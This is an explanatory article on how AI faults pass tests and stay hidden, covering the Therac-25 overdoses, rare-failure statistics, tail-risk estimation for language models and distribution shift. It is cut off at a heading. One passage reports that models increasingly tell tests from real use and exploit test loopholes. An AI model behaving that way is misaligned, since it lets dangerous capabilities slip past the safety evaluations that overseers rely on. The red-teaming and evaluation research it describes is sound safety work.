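# Latent failures in high-stakes AI deployments: how errors pass tests, stay hidden and become severe

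## What a latent failure is

A latent failure is a fault in a deployed system that has not yet caused visible harm. It has no effect until some condition brings it out, such as an unusual input, an operator who works faster than the designers expected, or the loss of a safeguard that used to mask it. Engineers encountered such faults in power stations, aircraft and medical equipment long before artificial intelligence (AI) was widely used, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. These faults can be especially hard to detect in AI systems because of how developers build and check them.

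### Training, testing and release

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They repeatedly run training examples through it, compare its output with the output they want, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. A model that sorts medical images learns from images that doctors have already labelled. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer. Nobody writes down the rules that result. A programmer looking for an error in ordinary software can, in principle, read the code that produces it, but a large model consists of billions of numbers that mean very little to a reader.

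Developers therefore judge a model mostly by what it does. They run it on a test set, a collection of cases that they have kept apart from the training data so that the model cannot score well just by having memorised them. Each case needs a ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge the output. If the test set holds *n* cases, and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the model gets case *i* right and 0 when it does not, then

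score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

A test score is an average over cases that somebody chose. Suppose a model that reads scans gets 990 of 1,000 test cases right, a score of 99 per cent. The ten errors may have no pattern, or they may be on the only ten patients in the set with some uncommon disease. In that second case, the model missed the disease every time and still scored 99 per cent. If the set contains no patients with the disease, the fault does not affect the score.

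When the results satisfy the developer, and in some fields a regulator, the developer releases the model, usually as one part of a larger product. The model is then exposed to its conditions of use, which are the full range of inputs, users and surroundings in real work. Makers of the most capable models also test for dangerous behaviour before release, but those tests have become harder to rely on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test itself, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

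A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong. Missing a tumour is one failure mode of a system that reads medical scans, and reporting a tumour that does not exist is another. The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system ends in a given kind of failure. A system therefore has many failure rates, which differ by failure mode and conditions of use, and a single test score combines them. A high-stakes deployment is the use of a system where an error can cause grave, widespread or irreversible harm. The stakes depend more on the use than on the model, since the same language model can suggest recipes in one product and drug doses in another. One bad answer in 10,000 is a nuisance when the answers are recipes but may be intolerable when they are drug doses. Ruling out a failure that rare takes far more test cases than most people would guess.

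### Reason's layered defences

The idea that accidents have dormant causes owes most to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason first studied everyday slips, such as the time he spooned cat food into a teapot, and moved on to industrial disasters in the 1980s. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first version of his accident model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes.

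Reason set out the best-known form of the model in *Human error* (2000). It starts from a distinction between active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system or the patient: slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules. At Chernobyl, for instance, the operators switched off one safety system after another. The effects of active failures are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. Some of these decisions make errors more likely at the workplace, through understaffing or time pressure. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Either kind of latent condition can lie dormant for years.

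Reason first used the term "latent failures", but changed it to "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness even if it wasn't a mistake. "Latent failure" still suits a defect in a product, such as a bug in a program or a blind spot in a model, while "latent condition" suits the circumstances that allowed the defect or left it without safeguards.

A well-run system has several layers of defence between a hazard and its possible victims, such as physical barriers, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and procedures. Reason compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. If three layers were independent and each failed once in 100 times, all three would fail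 together once in a million. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the model but warns that real barriers are often not independent. He argues that major accidents seldom come from such a coincidence and usually happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing.

Critics mainly complain that the picture is too simple and static. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, has called it a relabelled version of a 1930s theory in which an injury is the last in a row of falling dominoes, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, published in 2025, still classes both as chain-of-event models. Hopkins has a good answer, which is that the fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model each barrier failure is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. The criticism that the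 picture is static is harder to dismiss. Reason's text describes moving holes, but the drawing cannot show them, and neither explains what moves them. Li and Thimbleby (2014) instead proposed a "hot cheese" model, in which the layers are active and an extra defence may create new hazards.

The model is also easiest to apply in hindsight. After an accident, an investigator can identify the weaknesses that led to it, but beforehand there are a great many weaknesses, most of which will never matter. Hopkins grants that any accident has an infinite number of "but-for" causes, things without which it would not have occurred, and he presents the model as a way to learn from the past rather than to predict. Reason worried in 1997 that investigators had gone too far in chasing remote causes, yet he also held that latent conditions, unlike active failures, can be found and repaired before anyone is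 harmed. The Therac-25 case gives some support to both views.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. One person wrote its program in conventional code, with nothing learned from data, so it was not AI. But the fault is simple enough to follow from beginning to end, and Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) gives an unusually full record, drawn from lawsuits and regulators' files. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

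An earlier model, the Therac-20, was developed from a machine that could run without a computer. It kept mechanical interlocks, which block operation unless the parts are in a safe state, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this work to software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. AECL also reused program routines from the older machines.

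Both models could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger electron beam, which hits a target in front of the patient to produce the X-rays. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. In the Therac-25 program, one routine recorded the mode that the operator typed. A second routine used that record to set the beam's strength and its steering magnets, which took about eight seconds to set. A third used the same record to position the turntable. If the operator changed the mode after the second routine had read it, the turntable moved to the position for the new mode, but the beam stayed set for the old one. The program did not check that the two matched.

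At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident there. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, went back to correct it and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The display read "beam ready". She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. The dose display showed only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the beam was so strong that it had saturated the sensors. The machine often paused for minor problems, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the dose at 16,500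 to 25,000 rads in under a second. The man died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

In Reason's terms, the active failures here were a typing slip and a habitual keystroke. Everything else, including the broken monitor, was already in place.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago centre that used a Therac-20 for teaching, heard about this. Whenever a new class of students arrived, that machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week, then ran without trouble for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen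 were triggering the same software fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the only damage had been blown fuses.

Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context. Years of harmless use of the Therac-20 were evidence that its program and circuits were safe together, but not that the program was safe alone. Likewise, if an AI model has done well while a person checked every output, its record is evidence about the model and the checker together.

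The missing interlocks do not fully explain the accidents, though. The second overdose at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software fault, and nobody carefully investigated the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia. Leveson and Turner also blame poor follow-up of incident reports and unrealistic risk assessments. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, yet it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justification. Reason's optimism looks sound here. The timing fault was hard to see in 1983, but a reader of that analysis could have noticed that the machine's safety depended on software the analysis did not cover.

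### Three kinds of hidden fault

An accident of this sort looks the same to outsiders whether nobody could have foreseen the fault, testing could have found it, or somebody knew about it and did nothing. The differences matter because each case calls for a different remedy, and because the company has an interest in saying that nobody could have foreseen the fault.

Edward Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), came close to that explanation for the Therac-25. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without accident, so he thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results when such errors occur. This must be right for a fault that really is unforeseeable, because only an independent safeguard can help.

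The Tyler fault was probably not a latent failure. Students in Chicago triggered it repeatedly without trying. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that he meant hours of use. Unlike testers, ordinary users repeat the usual sequence of keystrokes rather than trying to break the software. A few days of testing with novices or very fast typists at the console might well have exposed the fault, though nobody can now prove it.

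By the spring of 1986, AECL also knew of earlier problems with the machine. A patient had suffered an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, and that November a Canadian radiation regulator had asked the company for additional hardware interlocks. In February 1986 AECL nevertheless wrote to the Yakima clinic, which had reported a suspicious burn, that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Hager says that company staff told him much the same when they came to examine the machine after the first accident in Tyler. On this record, AECL disregarded evidence of overdoses, but not necessarily the timing fault. Its quality control manager later testified that a "cursor up" problem had occurred at two clinics in 1985 and that the company believed it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner see no way to determine whether that problem was related to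 the timing fault.

So the same fault can change category over time. A reasonable tester might have missed a defect in 1983, but after the first credible report of a burn, the developer had a duty to look for it. Which category applies can be determined only from internal records showing what the developer tested, what reports it received, and the dates of both.

### What "catastrophic" means

Safety engineers use the word "catastrophe" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it involves many victims. Miller applied it to overdoses that harmed one patient at a time. The FDA put the Therac-25 in its most serious class of recall, which covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm to health or death, regardless of how many people they injure. "Catastrophic" thus covers a range from grave harm to individuals to harm across a whole population, as when a fault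 in one widely used system cuts people throughout a country off from medical care or money.

If people use a system *N* times, the failure rate is *p* and each failure does harm *h*, the expected total harm is roughly *N* × *p* × *h*, leaving aside failures that trigger others. The Therac-25 was catastrophic because *h* was enormous, even though *N* was small, with only eleven machines. Widely used software can do as much total harm with a smaller *h* because *N* is so large. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a model wrongly refuses one valid benefit claim in 1,000, an office with 5,000 valid claims a year will have about five wrongly refused claimants, whom a clerk can telephone. Across 50 million valid claims, there will be about 50,000, some of whom will have lost their homes before anyone notices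 a pattern.

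## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

The total harm that a widely used system does depends on its failure rate, which developers have to estimate from tests before release. The estimate is weakest for rare failures because a test set may well contain none of them. If a system passes every test, developers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of tests.

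### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate, and suppose that a developer runs *n* independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes such a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

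Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* tests would produce no failures.

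*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general formula. To show that the failure rate is below a tolerable value *p*ₜ, with a chance α of being fooled by luck, a developer needs at least −ln(α)/*p*ₜ tests without a failure. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.99 per cent increases −ln(α) from about 3 to about 9.2, which roughly triples the number of tests. Any failures during testing raise the upper limit on the failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that limit is about 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures, 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two.

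If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 cases has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, since 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. A million uses after release will produce about ten such failures on average, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high before release, the developer would need 300,000 clean cases. A clean run of 1,000 establishes only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. With 10 million uses a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far smaller, but the developer can't tell from this test.

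The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated 500 patients without a serious accident. By the same arithmetic, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 170.

Even these figures depend on good sampling. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testers must draw their cases at random from the real conditions of use, which is harder than using the system haphazardly. The testers must also recognise every wrong answer. The tests may also not be independent. A car's camera may take 30 pictures a second, but Gottschalk and colleagues assume that pictures taken less than a metre apart are too alike to count as separate tests.

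### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit long before AI developers. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure per billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such low failure rates. Software does not wear out, and a given input either triggers a fault or doesn't, but failures look random because inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program handles *K* inputs an hour and each one fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. For a system with a one-in-a-billion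 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Those figures are for control systems that testers cannot run much faster than real time. Many AI systems can be tested faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which testers could check at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A model that sorts scans or letters is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But somebody must still decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost for a car's vision system in Germany. Even on their most favourable assumptions, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images to show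 directly that the system was safe enough, at a cost of about €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's annual output.

The other standard reference on this limit is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Bloomfield and Rushby state the limit as a rule of thumb: after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another *n* hours without one are about even. The rule follows from assuming that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving *t* more hours after *T* failure-free ones is then *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *T*. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also includes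 the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering it without a death, so in practice the developer needs a considerably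 safer car. Less severe harms are much easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and by the same rule fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would rule out a rate that high.

To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just put a limit on it, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Derek Jones asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years, and Tesla sells more than a million cars a year. Strigini (2025) replied that the conclusion holds for anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents, and noted that the calculation assumes the car and how it is used don't change. A large fleet does gather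 evidence quickly, as Jones argues, but its cars would already be on public roads, exposing passengers and pedestrians to the risk that the testing was meant to rule out. A substantial software update would also make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if the systems fail independently. Suppose that harm occurs only if two systems fail together, and that the tolerable rate is one in 100 million. If their failures are independent, each system may fail once in 10,000 times, and fewer than 40,000 failure-free tests of each are enough, instead of 300 million of the pair. Gottschalk and colleagues tested redundancy with image classifiers and found that errors had a correlation of about 0.60 even between the most dissimilar ones. They used small academic data sets, so the figure may not apply to cars. If it did, two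 systems with those failure rates would fail together about six times in 100,000, which is 6,000 times the tolerable rate.

### Finding faults and fixing them

The calculations so far treat the system as fixed, but developers repair the faults they find. Butler and Finelli examined whether a record of successive repairs could justify more confidence than a test of the final version alone. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and below 0.001 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this improvement and extended it to the failure rate a flight system would need. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

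Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), derived a limit that does not depend on fitting a curve. Suppose that a program starts with *N* faults, and that fault *i* causes failures at a rate of λᵢ per hour. Programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and they introduce no new ones. Fault *i* then has a probability of exp(−λᵢ*T*) of still being there after *T* hours of use. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

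λᵢ × exp(−λᵢ*T*)

A frequent fault contributes little because programmers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one also contributes little, because it hardly ever acts. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative, (1 − λᵢ*T*) × exp(−λᵢ*T*), to zero. This gives λᵢ = 1/*T*, a fault that would appear about once in the whole period of use, and a contribution of 1/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so the expected failure rate from all *N* faults is at most

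*N*/(e*T*)

A program that began with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.0037 per hour, or one failure in about 270 hours. This limit is inversely proportional to running time, so even with a single initial fault, it would take 368 million hours, or 42,000 years, to reach the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic result in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested. Neither result is easy to apply to a learned model, because nobody can count the faults in billions of parameters, and retraining a model to correct one error may create another.

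Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued that repairs achieve little if each surprise is rare. For example, two fleets might both meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. Fleet A faces 200 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 200 million miles. Fleet B faces 200,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 200 billion miles. Both fleets drive 600 million miles, and engineers permanently fix every problem they meet. Fleet A's engineers fix about 190 kinds, and the rate of surprises falls by 95 per cent. Fleet B's engineers fix about 600 kinds, but the rate falls by only 0.3 per cent because the fleet has not yet met the remaining 199,400 or so.

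Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot demonstrate the safety that avionics requires, but he is more hopeful about repair. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model of his in which detecting and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Bishop and Koopman can both be right, because the benefit of repair depends on how many kinds of failure make up the total risk. There may be fewer kinds than there seem to be, since a repair to a learned model may fix more than the case that prompted it. A developer can get some idea of whether there are few kinds or many by watching whether the overall rate of surprises falls as repairs accumulate.

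### What prior knowledge can add

It would take roughly 115,000 years of testing to show that airliner software has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers justify flying with far less testing by examining how the software works and how its makers built it, and they use tests to supplement that knowledge. A natural objection to the figures above is therefore that they apply only to testers who know nothing else about the system.

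Bloomfield and Rushby put numbers on the reply. If examination of a system has made engineers 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. The gain is easy to verify. Suppose that the system, if it is faulty, fails at a rate λ. The chance that it survives another 10*n* hours, given that it has already survived *n*, is

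(0.95 + 0.05 × exp(−11λ*n*)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × exp(−λ*n*))

This probability never falls below about 96 per cent, whatever the value of λ. Without the prior knowledge, the earlier formula *T*/(*T* + *t*) gives one chance in eleven, or 9 per cent. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, likewise extended their own theory to programs that probably contain no defects.

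Developers can then build up the evidence in stages. With that prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing support 100,000 hours of operation, which may be enough for a small fleet's first year. That year's record supports a longer period with more aircraft, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman objects to this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when the prior confidence is well founded. They also concede that the earliest users face more risk than later ones.

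This result depends almost entirely on the prior confidence. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults must already believe, before running any tests, that it has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing. If the prior confidence is 1 per cent, the worst case in the formula drops from 96 per cent to about 2 per cent. For a large learned model, even 1 per cent would be generous. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand such models well enough to justify high prior confidence. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered, that can keep its errors from doing harm. Prior knowledge can then reduce the testing that a simple guard needs, much as an engineer can reason about a mechanical interlock, but it does little to reduce the testing that the model needs.

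### Estimating rare failures of language models

Testers can also get more information out of each test. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal 999 times and to dangerous instructions once. A tester who records one refusal learns very little about that query. Two recent methods instead estimate the probability that a query will produce a bad answer, even if none has appeared yet.

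Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the riskiest query in a much larger number of uses. Call a query's probability of producing the bad behaviour *r*. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *r*), which rises as *r* rises. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among *n* queries is the one that a share of 1/*n* exceeds. Setting ln(1/*n*) equal to *a*ψ + *b* gives

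ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and converting the score back into a probability gives

*r*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The formula as published has a minus sign in front of *b*, apparently by mistake.

In practice, −ln *r* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 8 for the worst in 100 queries and 4 for the worst in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.03 and 1.8 per cent. The method would predict 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 14 and 37 per cent, which are far higher than that of any query in the test.

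To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tried them on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the numbers of queries they tried. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those of a simpler statistical method were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release the model.

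These results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been out by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny because the researchers usually measured, for convenience, the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and looked for key information in them. The forecasts there gave warning in 75 per cent of the cases where the worst query's probability rose from below one half in the test to above it in the larger set.

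Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide a cheaper way to measure the probability for each query. They first make an unsafe copy of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the copy is running. The copy gives harmful answers much more often than the original does, so a small sample contains plenty of them. Each harmful answer then counts only as much as its probability under the original model warrants. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original gives answer *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

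(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

For instance, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the copy once in ten, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times likelier from the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate is 0.05 divided by 500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. A tester who took 500 answers from the original would see no harmful ones 95 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling to produce matching estimates. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate, so they blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few words.

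They also measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five fairly small models whose weights are public. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The ranking of models can also change as more answers are drawn. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B after a few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

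The figure of 74 per cent counts every request that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so most of the answers may still have been harmless. It also depends on the software judge that classified the answers. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms do not account for most of Llama's figure, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers. At this scale, a developer still has to know the judge's error rate about as precisely as the model's.

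### What the estimates assume about use

Both methods still require knowing the conditions of use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and queries after release come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, as would ordinary users who found new purposes for it. A developer can come closer to meeting the assumption by building the test from real use. The largest check by Jones and colleagues covered 100,000 queries per topic, far fewer than the billions that people send to language models every day.

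Angell and colleagues estimate risk for one exact wording at a time, and wording matters a great deal. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they put Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer at about one in 8 million. A paraphrase with much the same meaning raised it to 28 per cent. They can forecast the risk from unseen queries, but they checked those forecasts by randomly splitting a single collection of paraphrases, so the two parts were bound to be alike. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings. So far they have tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, whereas today's leading models often work through long tasks as agents.

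DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same reweighting technique for a car's cruise control and a drone. The resulting limit on the failure rate again holds only if the simulator resembles the real machine and the assumed operating conditions are right.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to include doubt about those conditions in the calculation. Let *u* be the share of uses that fall outside the conditions tested, one form of the problem known as distribution shift. Since the test provides no information about those uses, they assume the worst, that all of them fail. If the test puts a limit of *L* on the failure rate within the tested conditions, the limit for all uses is

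*L* × (1 − *u*) + *u*

Their example is a system that may miss no more than 0.2 per cent of stop signs. If 0.05 per cent of uses fall outside the tested conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed a border, the test must show a miss rate of about 0.15 per cent or less. If the share outside reached 0.2 per cent, even a perfect result on an unlimited number of tests would only just meet the target.

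## How changed conditions break a system that passed its tests

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The stop signs across the border are a simple case because they fall entirely outside the tested conditions. More often, familiar cases appear in new proportions, or a familiar input comes to mean something else. The old test score can then be misleading even if the testers did everything right.

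### Three forms of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a patient's record, and *y* the correct answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *P* gives the frequency of inputs and answers in the test data, and *Q* gives their frequency once the system is in use.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so *Q*(*x*) differs from *P*(*x*), but each input still has the same chance of each answer. This happens when a hospital starts to admit older patients, but patients with the same records have the same risks as before. In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, so *Q*(*y*) differs from *P*(*y*), but cases with each outcome look the same as before. For example, a flu season brings more flu patients with the usual symptoms. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so *Q*(*y*|*x*) differs from *P*(*y*|*x*).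 If doctors begin to give antibiotics as a precaution, an order for antibiotics becomes weaker evidence of infection.

Real events often combine these changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal, advises hospitals to ask whether new types of device are supplying a model's data. A new scanner changes the images and may also change what a bright spot in them means.

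The effect on the error rate follows from a short calculation. Let *e*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

error in the test = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × *e*(*x*, *y*)

error in use = Σ *Q*(*x*, *y*) × *e*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × *w*(*x*, *y*) × *e*(*x*, *y*)

where the weight *w* is *Q*(*x*, *y*)/*P*(*x*, *y*). The error in use is therefore the test error with each case counted according to how much more common it is in use. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of weight to estimate rare harmful answers. Suppose that a car's camera misreads 1 per cent of daytime images and 8 per cent of night images, and that a tenth of the test images show night. The test error is 1.7 per cent. If half of all driving takes place at night, the night images get a weight of 5 and the daytime ones a weight of about 0.56, and the error in use is 4.5 per cent.

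The formula fails where *P* is zero, because no weight can make up for a case missing from the test. If a tenth of driving is in snow but the test has none, the error in snow could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which is why Kläs and colleagues assumed that every use outside the tested conditions fails. Adding a single snowy image would hardly help, because it would carry a very large weight and the estimate would depend heavily on it.

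Theory offers one general guarantee. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, quote it as

|accuracy in the test − accuracy in use| ≤ *d*(*P*, *Q*)

where *d* is a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The guarantee is weak when the distance is large. With a distance of 0.4, a model that scores 95 per cent in the test could score anything from 55 per cent upwards in use.

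### When an outcome becomes rarer

Label shift can do damage even if the model recognises each kind of case as well as before. Suppose that a sepsis alarm sounds for 60 per cent of septic patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 per cent of other patients (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients in a hospital where 7 per cent develop sepsis, the alarm sounds for 420 of the 700 septic patients and 465 of the 9,300 others, so about 47 per cent of its alerts are right.

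In a hospital where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the same alarm sounds for 120 of 200 septic patients and 490 of 9,800 others. About four in five alerts are false, and staff may reasonably start to ignore them. Yet the model's overall accuracy has risen from 92.6 to 94.3 per cent, because the second hospital has a larger share of patients without sepsis, whom the model usually gets right. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the move had gone well.

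### Shortcuts

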